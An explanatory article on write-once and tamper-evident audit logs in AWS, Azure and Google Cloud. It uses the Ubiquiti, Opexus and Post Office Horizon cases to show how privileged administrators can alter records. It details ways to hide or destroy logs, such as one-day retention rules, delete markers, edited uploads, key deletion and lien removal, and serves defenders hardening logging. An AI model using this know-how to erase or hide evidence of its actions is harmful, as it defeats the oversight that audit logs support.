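# Write-once and tamper-evident logs that administrators cannot silently alter

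## Logs, administrators and silent alteration

An audit log records who did what on a computer system, and when, so that someone can check it later. Investigators use audit logs to reconstruct break-ins, and auditors use them to test whether staff followed the rules. The law often requires such records too. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that the US has more than 10,000 regulations on storing and managing data.

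The people who run a system usually run its log as well, which makes the log vulnerable. Someone with enough access can edit or delete past entries, or switch off recording before doing something they want to hide. Engineers have two main defences. Write-once storage (also called WORM, for "write once, read many") prevents data from being overwritten or deleted until a set date. A tamper-evident log may still be open to alteration, but any change leaves a discrepancy that a checker can find. How well either defence works depends on how much power the person trying to alter the log has, and the hardest person to defend against is an administrator who holds every right in an organisation's cloud.

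### What one entry holds

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a log as a series of entries, each with information about one event. *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), contains a good example. CloudTrail is AWS's audit log service, and bedrock-mantle is an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests, through which customers query AI models on the Amazon Bedrock service. AWS made up the names and numbers in the example, but the format is real.

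| Part of the entry | Content of the specimen |
|---|---|
| Time | 30 May 2026, 14:32:11 UTC |
| Identity | A user called userxyz, with an account number and an access key |
| Action | CreateInference, a query to an AI model |
| Object | The model Claude Opus 4.7, within a project called proj_abc123 |
| Result | No error code |

NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires an audit record to establish six things: the type of event, when it happened, where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of whoever or whatever took part. The specimen record covers all six, since it also gives the caller's network address and the AWS region. It shows that userxyz queried Claude Opus 4.7 but contains neither the prompt nor the model's answer, so someone who reads it later can't tell what userxyz wanted.

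Each field also means something narrower than its name suggests. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* defines the time as the moment the request finished, by the clock of the AWS machine that handled it. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines the identity as a cloud identity and the credentials behind the request, so the entry looks the same whether the request came from the key's owner, a colleague who shares the key, or a thief who copied it. AWS copies the specimen's "team: platform" field word for word from what the caller supplied.

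AWS adds an error code to a CloudTrail entry when a request fails, so an entry without one indicates success. Researchers at the security company Sysdig noticed that from July 2024 some failed calls to Bedrock models appeared in CloudTrail as if they had succeeded. Nobody had tampered with those entries, but they were wrong when they were written, so protecting the stored records would not have corrected them.

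### From the event to the reader

The specimen starts as a request that userxyz's program sends to the endpoint. The service handles the request and generates an event. CloudTrail, the collector, gathers that event with others into a file and delivers the file to a store, in this case a "bucket" (a container in Amazon's storage service S3). The customer picks the bucket in advance by setting up what AWS calls a trail. Finally, a reader, such as an auditor, a security team, or a program that raises alarms, opens the file.

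According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, CloudTrail delivers logs to an S3 bucket in about five minutes on average, but AWS does not guarantee this time. If CloudTrail can't reach the bucket, it keeps trying for 30 days. When an event arrives late or has to be corrected, CloudTrail adds a field to the entry that gives the reason. One possible reason is an outage that prevented a service from logging at all, which AWS calls exceptionally rare.

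AWS also keeps an "Event history" of the past 90 days, separate from any trail. AWS describes this history as immutable, and the customer's changes to trails do not affect it. The specimen would never appear there because the Event history holds only management events.

### Management events and data events

A management event changes how a cloud is set up: someone creates an account, widens a permission or starts a log. A data event reads, writes or uses what is in the cloud, for example by opening a stored file or querying a model. (In practice providers also file some requests that merely look up settings under management.)

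Providers treat these two kinds of event differently. CloudTrail logs management events by default but logs data events only if the customer asks. AWS's *Logging data events* adds that logging data events costs extra and that they often come in high volumes. Google's defaults are similar. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* states that logs of administrative activity are always on and customers cannot disable them, while logs of access to data are off by default for every service except BigQuery, a database product. Google says this is because data access logs can be quite large.

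On default settings, userxyz's query would have left no entry in CloudTrail. Bedrock's endpoints label queries differently. An older endpoint, bedrock-runtime, treats ordinary model queries as management events and logs them at no extra cost, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. A company that moves its software from the older endpoint to the newer one can accidentally stop recording who queried which model if no one switches on data events.

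### The full-rights administrator

An AWS account is a container for a customer's resources. It comes with one sign-in identity, the root user, and AWS warns that anyone with the root user's credentials has unrestricted access to everything in the account. Larger customers hold many accounts and join them into an organisation. The customer creates and governs the organisation from one of these, the management account, which AWS calls the "ultimate owner of the organization". The others are member accounts.

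An administrator in the AWS management account can limit what people in the member accounts may do, but AWS notes that these limits do not affect users in the management account itself. The administrator can also carry out some root-level tasks inside member accounts. AWS's examples include deleting a bucket's misconfigured access policy and re-enabling a member account's root credentials.

The full-rights administrator is a person who holds every permission in an organisation's cloud, including its top-level account, but has no control over outside parties or the cloud provider's staff, even through bribery. On AWS, this means root access to every account, including the management account. The administrator can change any setting that AWS lets a customer change, create or remove any user, and open any data store protected only by the organisation's own permissions. They cannot edit records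 in systems that the provider runs for itself or alter a copy that a regulator already holds.

Few organisations would knowingly give one employee all these powers, and the usual remedy is to let only some privileged users manage the logs. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, which reproduces a NIST control that sets this limit, warns that privileged users who are themselves being audited may inhibit the auditing or modify its records. But the limit only moves the problem, because somebody still appoints the smaller group, and in an AWS organisation the management account has final control. The definition also covers an outsider who steals the top credentials, because the cloud gives the same powers to whoever presents them. In at least one exception, a new set-up that AWS is releasing to a limited number of customers, AWS manages the organisation-wide policies itself,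 so the customer's top administrator has less power.

### Prevention, detection and completeness

Suppose an administrator with full rights wants to delete userxyz's query from the audit log that recorded it. If the log file is in write-once storage under a retention lock, which prevents anyone from deleting the file before a set date, the attempt fails and the auditor can still find the entry. If the file is in ordinary storage but a fingerprint of its contents is kept out of the administrator's reach, the administrator can delete the entry, but the fingerprint will no longer match the file. The auditor can then tell that someone changed the file, though not necessarily what it used to contain.

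If nobody had switched on data events, the log file would never have contained the query, yet the lock would still hold and the fingerprint would still match. The log would be incomplete, meaning that it lacks an entry for an event that should have one.

The NIST catalogue's control on protecting audit information, as Open Security Architecture lists it, offers write-once media, storage on separate systems and cryptographic protection, all of which act on records that already exist. Whether the log is complete depends on other controls, which are looser than one might expect. NIST asks an organisation to choose which event types to log and to explain why they are enough for later investigations. The organisation also chooses how to respond when logging fails. The options NIST mentions include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records and ceasing to generate new ones.

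A checker also cannot easily tell from the log itself whether it is complete. CloudTrail gives each entry a unique identifier but does not number entries in sequence, and the entries in a file come in no fixed order, so a missing entry leaves no visible gap. The checker needs to compare the log with another record, such as the bill for model usage.

Preventing alteration depends on who holds the records. Crosby and Wallach considered it impractical to stop an untrusted party from destroying or altering digital records it holds, so they aimed only to detect tampering. Cloud write-once storage avoids this problem by leaving the disks with the provider. The administrator has to send requests to the storage service, which can refuse them.

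### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint in the example is a hash, a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from data. SHA-256, a common method, always gives 64 characters, whether the input is one entry or a year of them. Changing 14:32 to 14:33 in the specimen produces a hash that looks nothing like the old one. Nobody can feasibly construct different data to match a given hash.

Crosby and Wallach rely on a slightly stronger assumption, that an attacker cannot find any two pieces of data that share a hash. The difference matters because an insider who controls what goes into the log could otherwise prepare an honest version and a doctored version in advance, both with the same hash.

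A hash stored beside a file without safeguards does not protect the file, because anyone who can edit the file can also compute a new hash and replace the old one. The hash must either be stored where that person cannot change it or be digitally signed. The signer uses a secret key to create the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that it belongs to exactly those data. *AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* reproduces NIST's description of a signed hash, in which the organisation keeps the secret key confidential and distributes the public key so that others can verify the hash.

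A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed the data, but not that the data are true. It is also only as reliable as the key's protection, because a full-rights administrator who can use the key can alter the log and sign the result. Tamper-evident designs differ largely in who holds the key and who else has a copy of the hash. Some designs also include each hash in the input to the next, forming a hash chain, so that a change to an old entry invalidates every later hash.

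### Silent and visible alteration

Silent alteration means changing, removing or preventing a record without leaving a sign that a checker would notice. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* shows a log entry for a user named Mary_Major starting logging on a trail, including the time and her credentials. AWS counts setting up logging as a management event, and deleting a trail also produces an entry. That entry goes into the 90-day Event history, which the deletion does not affect, so an administrator who deletes a trail leaves a visible record for 90 days.

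Crosby and Wallach argue that tamper evidence requires auditing. They add that if a log's operator knows nobody will audit a particular new entry, tampering with that entry will go undiscovered, and the log is not tamper-evident.

Visible alteration can also do lasting damage. If an administrator openly deletes a year of records, the checker knows that something is missing, and perhaps who removed it, but not what the records would have shown. Someone with enough to hide might accept being caught in order to destroy them.

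### Five questions for any log

Five questions show how well a logging design resists tampering by an administrator with full rights. The answers below cover the simplest case, a CloudTrail trail that delivers to an ordinary bucket in the organisation's own account, with no lock and no stored hashes.

1. Can the administrator change old entries? Yes. The log files are ordinary files, and root access extends to every resource in the account.
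2. Can the administrator remove old entries or make them unreadable? Yes. Encryption matters here as well as deletion, because an encrypted file is useless once its key is gone.
3. Can the administrator stop the recording? In part. A trail stops on command, while AWS goes on collecting management events in the Event history. Data events such as userxyz's query have no such backstop.
4. Can the administrator write false entries? Yes. An invented file can go into the bucket like any other. An action under a colleague's credentials is harder to spot, since CloudTrail would record it faithfully and the entry would still point to the wrong person.
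5. Who would notice, and how soon? Possibly nobody. News of a stopped trail could reach a reader within minutes, but an edited file in an ordinary bucket bears no mark of the edit. NIST offers an optional control under which failures of logging set off alerts within seconds. The organisation decides who receives those alerts, and a full-rights administrator can change the list.

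## Three incidents in which privileged users could alter records

Three court cases show how people with privileged access could alter records. At the American companies Ubiquiti and Opexus, insiders tried to erase evidence of a crime. At the British Post Office, a contractor's support staff could write entries into other people's accounts, and the archive that preserved those entries was not enough to establish who had made them.

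### Ubiquiti, 2020

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York company that makes wireless networking equipment. Prosecutors call it "Company-1", but Pierson (2021) and other reporters identified it as Ubiquiti. Sharp administered the company's AWS cloud and also had credentials for its servers at GitHub, where companies store program code. His access was close to that of an administrator with full rights, although prosecutors didn't say in their announcements whether he had root access to every account.

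In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp used his access to download gigabytes of confidential data. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* reports that, to cover his tracks, he altered the company's log retention policies and renamed session files so that coworkers would seem responsible. Wiz's *Ubiquiti incident*, an entry in the security company's database of cloud attacks, adds that he cut retention to one day on the S3 bucket that CloudTrail used.

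Companies often set a storage service to delete files automatically at a certain age, because old logs cost money to keep. Sharp set that age to one day, so he didn't have to find the entries about himself. S3 would delete them along with everyone else's, and an investigator who arrived a week later would find a log that was short but otherwise normal. A retention lock would have kept the files despite the new rule.

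The rule change was probably logged too, because AWS treats changes to a bucket's deletion rules as management events, which appear in the 90-day Event history. Any entry from December 2020 would have expired by the end of March 2021. Prosecutors have not said whether anyone at Ubiquiti checked the history before the entry expired.

Ubiquiti discovered the theft and notified customers on 11 January 2021. It also put Sharp on the team responding to the breach because nobody yet suspected him, according to The Record's *Former Ubiquiti employee charged with hacking and extorting company*. While on that team, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, in return for the stolen data and the details of a supposed "backdoor" into its systems. Ubiquiti refused, and Sharp published some of the files.

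Sharp's home internet connection revealed his identity. He had been using Surfshark, a virtual private network (VPN) that replaces a user's visible network address with one of its own. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, a temporary outage at his home exposed his real address during the theft. The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case* adds that a log captured the address while he was copying code from GitHub. It is unclear whether the log was Ubiquiti's or GitHub's.

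Investigators also had records showing that Sharp bought a Surfshark subscription in July 2020. When FBI agents searched his home on 24 March 2021, he told them he had not used Surfshark before the breach came to light. The agents showed him the purchase records, and he replied that someone else must have used his PayPal account. As an administrator, Sharp could shorten how long Ubiquiti kept its logs, but he had no control over the records of a payment company or a VPN provider.

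A few days after the search, Sharp posed as a whistleblower and falsely told journalists that an unknown hacker had gained root access to Ubiquiti's AWS accounts. The share price fell by about 20% between 30 and 31 March, reducing the company's value by more than $4 billion. Such a claim is hard to rebut quickly when the logs are incomplete.

Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023 to intentionally damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and lying to the FBI. In May 2023 a judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay about $1.6 million in restitution. Prosecutors described the damage as his changes to the log retention policies and other files, so in their view reducing how long a system keeps its logs damages the system even if every program on it still runs.

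Ubiquiti's system failed the second of the five questions, because Sharp could arrange for entries to disappear, and the fourth, because he could make his sessions look like a coworker's. It also did badly on the fifth, because Sharp was one of the people who should have noticed.

### Opexus, February 2025

Opexus, a software company in Washington, D.C., supplies more than 45 US federal agencies and stores data for some of them. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* reports that Opexus's products include systems for government audits and for requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the law that lets the public ask for government documents. Opexus employed the twins Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who had both gone to prison after pleading guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company found out about Sohaib's conviction,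 it fired both brothers in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

The company had cut off Sohaib's access at about the time it fired him, but Muneeb's still worked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of what prosecutors say happened next.

| Time (p.m., approximate) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 | Sohaib's network connection and Windows account stop working |
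| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails; Muneeb connects |
| 4:56 | Muneeb locks other users out of a government database and deletes it |
| 4:58 | Muneeb deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear a database server's logs after deleting databases |
| 5:14 | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb promises to clean up |
| 5:44 | Muneeb asks an AI tool how to clear all event and application logs from a Windows server |
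| 5:52 | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | Muneeb copies about 1,805 files belonging to a federal agency to a USB drive |

By 4:55, Muneeb was no longer an administrator, but the servers accepted commands from any account that still worked. CyberScoop reported that Opexus later said it had addressed the errors that left the twins with access.

The loss of 96 databases was a visible alteration, but it still did lasting harm. The Record, citing Bloomberg, reports that some agencies permanently lost every FOIA request filed between 14 and 18 February, and that another lost its request records from 18 February to 18 March. The first gap is only four days long, which suggests that those agencies could restore older requests from a backup made around 14 February.

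Prosecutors allege that the brothers deleted event logs as well as databases, but do not say when or which logs, so it is less clear what happened to the audit logs. They also say that on about 21 February a co-conspirator wiped both men's company laptops by reinstalling the operating system.

Investigators could still reconstruct much of what happened. Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025) reports that Opexus and an outside security firm each wrote a report on the incident, and that the brothers denied wrongdoing at the time. *Virginia twins arrested for conspiring to destroy government databases* (2025) identifies the firm as Mandiant and relays its finding that Muneeb deleted 33 databases in a row while he was still in the meeting with human resources. Mandiant also found the copying to the USB drive. Since someone had wiped the laptop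 involved, either a record of the copying existed elsewhere or the wipe was incomplete, but the public accounts don't specify which.

They also do not explain how prosecutors obtained the AI queries. The indictment quotes the queries and gives their times, but it does not name the tool or the source. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases*, which announced the arrests in December 2025, does not identify them either. The AI company might have handed over records of Muneeb's account, or investigators might have found traces on one of the laptops and phones they seized. Opexus could also have been monitoring its own equipment. It is also unclear how prosecutors learned what the brothers said aloud at 5:14, because the indictment quotes the conversation without mentioning a recording.

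How far the log can be trusted depends on where it came from. Nobody at Opexus could have altered a copy held by the AI company, but anyone with the laptop could have altered a browser history stored on it. The log was also more informative because it included the text of the queries. An entry like the CloudTrail specimen for userxyz would have shown that Muneeb queried a model at 4:59, one minute after deleting a database, but not that he was asking how to remove the evidence.

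Muneeb pleaded guilty on 15 April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. Sohaib had signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts, but when the judge asked him that day whether he was pleading guilty by his own choice, he answered "no" and withdrew. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) then allowed prosecutors to use a redacted version of the signed statement at his trial. The judge reasoned that Sohaib had signed the agreement voluntarily and that it waived his right to exclude the statement if he withdrew.

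On 7 May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* gave his sentencing date as 9 September and the maximum penalty as 21 years. By July, the department's case page listed the next court date as a sentencing hearing on 16 December but did not name the brother concerned. No public report of a sentence for either man had appeared by early December.

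Opexus failed the second question because one working account was enough to delete the databases and, if the indictment is right, event logs too. On the fifth question, the deletions were obvious afterwards, but they went on for almost an hour without anyone cutting off Muneeb's access.

### The Post Office Horizon system

The Post Office case concerned false entries and who had made them, and the records could mislead without anyone deleting anything. Self-employed sub-postmasters run most British post offices, and the Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their branch accounts. From 1999 they kept those accounts on Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu built and operated. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office demanded repayment and often prosecuted. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and Parliament overturned most of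 the convictions in 2024.

A group of about 550 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser gave the Horizon Issues judgment in *Bates v Post Office*. He found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls many times. He also had to decide whether Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

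Fraser found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert, edit and delete transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. The Post Office had denied this for years. In 2015, it stated in response to a BBC programme that neither it nor Fujitsu could edit the transactions that branches had recorded.

How Fujitsu staff could alter records depended on the version of Horizon. Until 2010 each branch stored its transactions on the computers at its own counters, which copied them to Fujitsu's central servers. Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support centre in the early 2000s, testified that he and his colleagues could access those counter computers remotely. Fujitsu's witnesses first disputed parts of his account and then accepted that staff could insert transactions at a counter. From 2010 the accounts were stored in a central database. Fujitsu had a tool for adding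 correcting transactions to that database, and some of its support staff also had a role that let them change or delete its data.

This access was legitimate in part because software faults sometimes left errors in a branch's accounts that only a technician could repair. But a repair changes accounts for which somebody else is liable. In one case in 2007, Fujitsu's staff corrected a branch's accounts by inserting an entry, and someone advised in the support record against telling the branch.

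A Fujitsu design document from 2002 described the company's support staff as having unrestricted and unaudited access to all systems, including the computers on branch counters. The logs of privileged users presented in court went back only to 2009. Until July 2015, they recorded when these users logged on and off, but not what they did in between. For most of Horizon's life, nobody could use these logs to establish how often Fujitsu's staff had changed branch accounts, or which accounts they had changed.

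The archive of transactions was much better protected. Horizon copied branch transactions to an audit store at Fujitsu and sealed the files there with a cryptographic fingerprint. When the Post Office wanted evidence against a sub-postmaster, it could ask Fujitsu for an extract, and Fujitsu's staff would check the seals when retrieving the files. In their standard witness statement, they went further and said the integrity of the audit data was guaranteed from its origin onwards.

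The seal showed that a file had not changed since it entered the archive, but not who had written its entries, so it could not support the words "from its origin". If a technician inserted a transaction at a counter, Horizon copied it to the archive and sealed it like any other transaction, and the seal would pass every later check.

Readers therefore had to rely on the labels inside an entry to tell whether it had been inserted. Torstein Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office, at first told the court that inserted entries in the older system would stand out because they carried a position number above 32, higher than a real counter would have. He later corrected this. Staff could also insert entries under an ordinary counter number, and someone reading the archive could then mistake them for the branch's own.

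Inserted entries may not have caused most of the false shortfalls. The judgment attributes a large part of the trouble to bugs, and the surviving records could not show how often Fujitsu's staff had intervened. But when a sub-postmaster denied making an entry, the archive appeared to prove otherwise, and the records that might have supported the denial either did not exist or lacked enough detail.

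The archive survived, but Fujitsu held it and sub-postmasters could not search it themselves. Horizon failed the fourth question most clearly, because privileged staff could write entries that looked like someone else's. Live branch data also failed the first two questions, since staff could edit and delete it. Sub-postmasters had the strongest reason to look for changes but the least access to the records, and for years Fujitsu kept no adequate log of how its own staff used their access.

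## Write-once cloud storage: S3 Object Lock and its equivalents

Nickolas Sharp could limit the retention of Ubiquiti's logs to one day because S3 deletes ordinary files for anyone with the right permissions. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also offer write-once storage, which can block such deletions. The consultancy Cohasset Associates has assessed Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, for use under US securities rules. Some Object Lock settings do not stop an administrator with full rights from deleting files.

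### How S3 Object Lock works

In an ordinary bucket, a new file replaces any older file with the same name. Object Lock requires versioning, which makes S3 keep both files as separate versions, each with its own identifier. Requesting the file by name returns the newest version. Once a customer enables Object Lock on a bucket, nobody can disable it or suspend versioning, according to AWS's *Configuring S3 Object Lock*.

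Enabling Object Lock does not lock anything by itself. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that S3 stores a retain-until date with each locked version. The customer can set this date for each file or give the bucket a default period, such as 365 days, which S3 counts from when each version was created. Anyone with permission to set the date can also postpone it. The retention mode determines whether anyone can move it earlier.

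In governance mode, users can delete a locked version or shorten its lock only if they have a special permission and include an explicit instruction in the request to bypass the lock. S3's web console adds this instruction automatically for anyone with the permission. A full-rights administrator has the permission, so governance mode does not protect a log from them. AWS suggests using this mode to stop most users from deleting locked versions, or to test retention settings before making them permanent.

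In compliance mode, no user, including the root user, can delete or overwrite the version, shorten its retention period or switch it to governance mode. AWS's support staff can't delete the files either, according to the cloud consultancy DoiT. The only documented way to delete the version early is to close the AWS account.

A legal hold locks an object version until someone removes the hold, for example during a lawsuit. It is independent of the retention period, so a version can have both, and bypassing governance mode does not lift it. But anyone with permission to place legal holds can also remove them. If no retention period applies, an administrator with full rights can lift the hold and immediately delete the version.

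### Event holds

Sometimes a company knows how long it must keep a record after some event but not when the event will happen. AWS added variable retention for these cases in September 2026 (*Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds*, 2026). The customer places an "event hold" on a file and chooses a retention period, which starts when someone releases the hold.

Suppose a company wants to keep a log for one year after an investigation closes. It places an event hold on the log in compliance mode, with a duration of one year. While the hold is on, the retain-until date stays one year ahead of the current date. If someone releases the hold on 1 February 2027, the date stops moving and the file stays locked until 1 February 2028. Reducing the duration before releasing the hold would not unlock the file any sooner, because S3 never moves the date backwards.

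AWS's *Flexibly control Amazon S3 Object Lock retention based on real business events* presents the delay as a chance to recover from an attack. An intruder with valid credentials has to release the hold and then wait out the full delay before destroying the data, which gives the owner time to notice. A company can also let one person release holds and another delete files. An administrator with full rights can take over both roles but still has to wait. CloudTrail logs each release, but the wait is useful only if someone else is watching for releases.

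Before event holds were available, a company could set a retention date far in the future and pay for the extra storage, or run a program that kept extending the date, often every 30 days. The second method is fragile because an administrator can stop the program and wait for the last date to pass.

### A log file locked for 365 days

Suppose that on 30 May 2026 CloudTrail delivered the file containing userxyz's query to a bucket with a default retention period of 365 days in compliance mode. S3 would set the retain-until date to 30 May 2027. The table shows what happens if an administrator with full rights then makes four requests.

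| Date | Request | Response from S3 | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Shorten the period to one day | Refused; the date stays 30 May 2027 | The original file |
| 2 June 2026 | Permanently delete the version, giving its identifier | Refused with error 403, "Access Denied" | The original file |
| 3 June 2026 | Simple delete, giving only the file's name | Accepted; S3 adds a delete marker | "Not Found" when asking by name; the original when asking by version |
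| 4 June 2026 | Upload an edited file under the same name | Accepted; S3 stores a new version | The edited file when asking by name; the original when asking by version |

The first two requests fail outright. The last two succeed without touching the original, but they change what an ordinary reader sees.

A delete marker is an empty placeholder that becomes the file's current version. AWS's *Working with delete markers* explains that the file disappears from ordinary listings. Users can still detect the marker, because the "Not Found" response includes a line showing that one is present, and a listing of all versions shows both the marker and the original. If someone removes the marker, a request by name finds the file again, as AWS's *Managing delete markers* describes. The lock does not protect the marker, so it may be gone by the time an auditor looks.

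Automatic deletion rules can also add delete markers to locked files, according to AWS's *Object Lock considerations*. If Ubiquiti had used compliance mode, Sharp's one-day rule could have hidden the logs but not destroyed them. An investigator who looked only at the ordinary listing might have thought the logs were gone.

The edited upload is harder to notice because nothing seems to be missing. The bucket's default retention also locks the edited version until 4 June 2027, five days after the lock on the original ends. During those five days, the administrator could permanently delete the original but not the edited copy. An auditor therefore needs to list all the versions before the first lock expires and ask why a finished log file has more than one.

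### Azure and Google

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, stores files as "blobs" in containers. A customer can set a time-based retention policy on a container. The policy starts unlocked so that the customer can test it, and anyone with the right permissions can shorten or delete it. Once someone locks the policy, nobody can delete it or shorten the retention period, and customers can extend the period at most five times. Microsoft recommends locking the policy within 24 hours in most cases.

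Unlike S3, Azure without versioning rejects any upload that reuses an existing blob's name, so an edited log can't replace the original. Microsoft's *Container-level write once, read many (WORM) policies for immutable blob data* adds that Azure still rejects these uploads after the retention period ends, although the blob can then be deleted.

Azure can also let a program append to a locked log without changing existing entries. The retention period then runs from the last addition. If a log with a 90-day policy grows for 10 days, Azure keeps it for 100 days from its creation. This suits a log that grows continuously, but someone with write access can still append false entries.

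An administrator might try to delete the container or the storage account instead of the blobs. Azure deletes a container with a locked policy only if the container is empty, and it won't delete a storage account while a protected container in it still holds a blob. Microsoft doesn't guarantee these protections if the customer stops paying, in which case the ordinary data retention terms in the customer's contract apply.

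Azure keeps an audit log of changes to a container's locked policy for as long as the policy exists. The log holds up to seven commands, with the user and time of each. Azure keeps no such log for policies set on individual versions.

Google's equivalent is Bucket Lock. A retention policy stops anyone from deleting or replacing a file in the bucket until the file reaches a set age. The customer can shorten or remove the policy until someone locks it, and Google Cloud's *Buckets* warns that locking is irreversible. Once the policy is locked, an attempt to shorten it produces an error, and nobody can delete the bucket until every file in it has reached the required age.

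Google buckets belong to a project, which plays a role similar to an AWS account. When someone locks a bucket's policy, Google automatically places a lien on the project, which blocks its deletion. The lien prevents accidental deletion, but according to Google Cloud, anyone with permission to change liens can remove it. The project's owner role includes that permission, so an owner can remove the lien and then delete the project. Google also offers locks on individual files, but for those, Google Cloud promises only to place the lien "at best effort".

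| | S3 Object Lock | Azure retention policy | Google Bucket Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator can undo | Governance mode | Unlocked policy | Unlocked policy |
| Administrator cannot undo | Compliance mode | Locked policy | Locked policy |
| Files already in the bucket or container | Need a separate operation | Covered | Covered |
| Upload under an existing name | Adds a new version | Refused unless versioning is on | Refused unless versioning is on |
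| Longest period | 100 years | 400 years | 100 years |
| Deletion of the surrounding account or project | Possible by closing the AWS account | Refused while protected blobs remain | Possible after removing the lien |

### What the lock leaves out

A strict lock helps with the first two of the five questions, because the administrator can no longer edit old entries or delete them before the set date. It helps much less with entries that never reach the locked store or with false entries.

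A lock preserves a file as it stood when the lock took effect. S3's default lock setting applies only to new files, and AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock* directs customers to a separate bulk operation for existing ones. Azure and Google policies cover existing files automatically, but if someone edited a file before the policy took effect, the policy protects the edited version. CloudTrail delivers logs quickly, which leaves little time to alter them before they are locked. If a company builds its own logs and uploads them once a night, each day's entries are unprotected until the upload.

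An administrator can also remove a bucket's default retention settings, so that later files arrive without a lock. Even with the default in place, an upload that specifies its own retention settings overrides it. AWS therefore recommends an organisation-wide policy that rejects uploads without the required lock. The administrator of a single account cannot override this policy, but a full-rights administrator also controls the management account and could change it. Files that are already locked would stay locked.

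Object Lock does not detect entries that never arrived, whether because nobody turned on data events or because an administrator stopped the trail. S3's own access logs, which record requests to a bucket, cannot be delivered directly to a bucket with Object Lock. To lock them, a company has to copy them to such a bucket, and they can be altered until it does.

A lock protects false entries as well as true ones, just as the seals on the Post Office's Horizon archive did.

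Locks also expire. The main judgment about Horizon's reliability came twenty years after the system's introduction in 1999, so a 365-day lock would have been little help to the sub-postmasters. An organisation can extend a lock if a dispute begins before it expires. But someone has to know that the records matter, and the people who run the system may have no reason to tell that person.

### Locked files and encryption keys

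S3 encrypts all new files by default, so a reader needs both the file and its decryption key. Object Lock protects the file but not the key. AWS warns that files encrypted with a customer-managed key may become unreadable if someone deletes that key. The lock would then still keep the file containing userxyz's query in its bucket until 30 May 2027, but nobody could read the query.

AWS waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a key. During that time the key doesn't work, but the customer can still cancel the deletion. CloudTrail logs both the request and the deletion, and the customer can set an alarm for any attempt to use the key during the wait. If someone other than the administrator is checking, they can notice the deletion in time to cancel it. After the wait, the loss is generally permanent.

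Google Cloud does not allow a key that encrypts a locked file to be destroyed until the file's retention period has ended and any holds on it have been removed. This protects against permanent loss, but an administrator can still disable the key. The file is then unreadable until someone enables the key again, so a log could be unavailable when an auditor asks for it.

An administrator whose actions a log records should not control the log's encryption key. The simplest solution is to let the cloud provider own the key. AWS customers, for example, cannot delete keys that AWS owns or manages. AWS took this approach in a backup product called a logically air-gapped vault. Its *Logically air-gapped vault* describes the product as always locked in compliance mode and encrypted with an AWS-owned key. AWS says it used its own key partly to protect backups if a customer's key was deleted.

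AWS later let customers use their own keys for these vaults, because some have rules about who controls their encryption. It still recommends AWS's own keys in most cases. An organisation that uses AWS's keys relies on the provider to keep them safe and cannot make its data unreadable by withdrawing a key, which is an advantage for an audit log.

An organisation has to choose the encryption key before the lock starts. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) announced that, since January 2026, customers can change a stored file's key without moving the file. AWS does not allow this change while a file is locked, so an administrator can't switch a locked log to a key they control. But a company that locked years of logs under a vulnerable key also can't switch them to a safer one until the locks expire. It could make new copies under a different key, but it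 would still have to keep the old ones.

### The cost of irreversibility

If administrators can't undo a lock, they also can't correct a mistake in setting it. In *Are objects under compliance mode with retention period deletable?*, a question on an AWS forum, a user asked what would happen to data in a bucket that someone had set to compliance mode for 100 years. A respondent repeated that not even the root user could delete it. Unless it closed the account, the company would have to keep the data and pay to store it.

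Customers can reduce this risk by testing their settings in governance mode or, on Azure, with an unlocked policy. An S3 customer can also set a maximum retention period for a bucket, so that someone who types 3,650 days instead of 365 gets an error. Some mistakes remain possible even without a strict lock. *immutableStorageWithVersioning enabled even though policy is removed* describes an Azure user who deleted an unlocked policy but still could not delete the container. The account-wide feature behind the policy cannot be turned off, and Azure would not delete a container that still held blobs or old versions of them.

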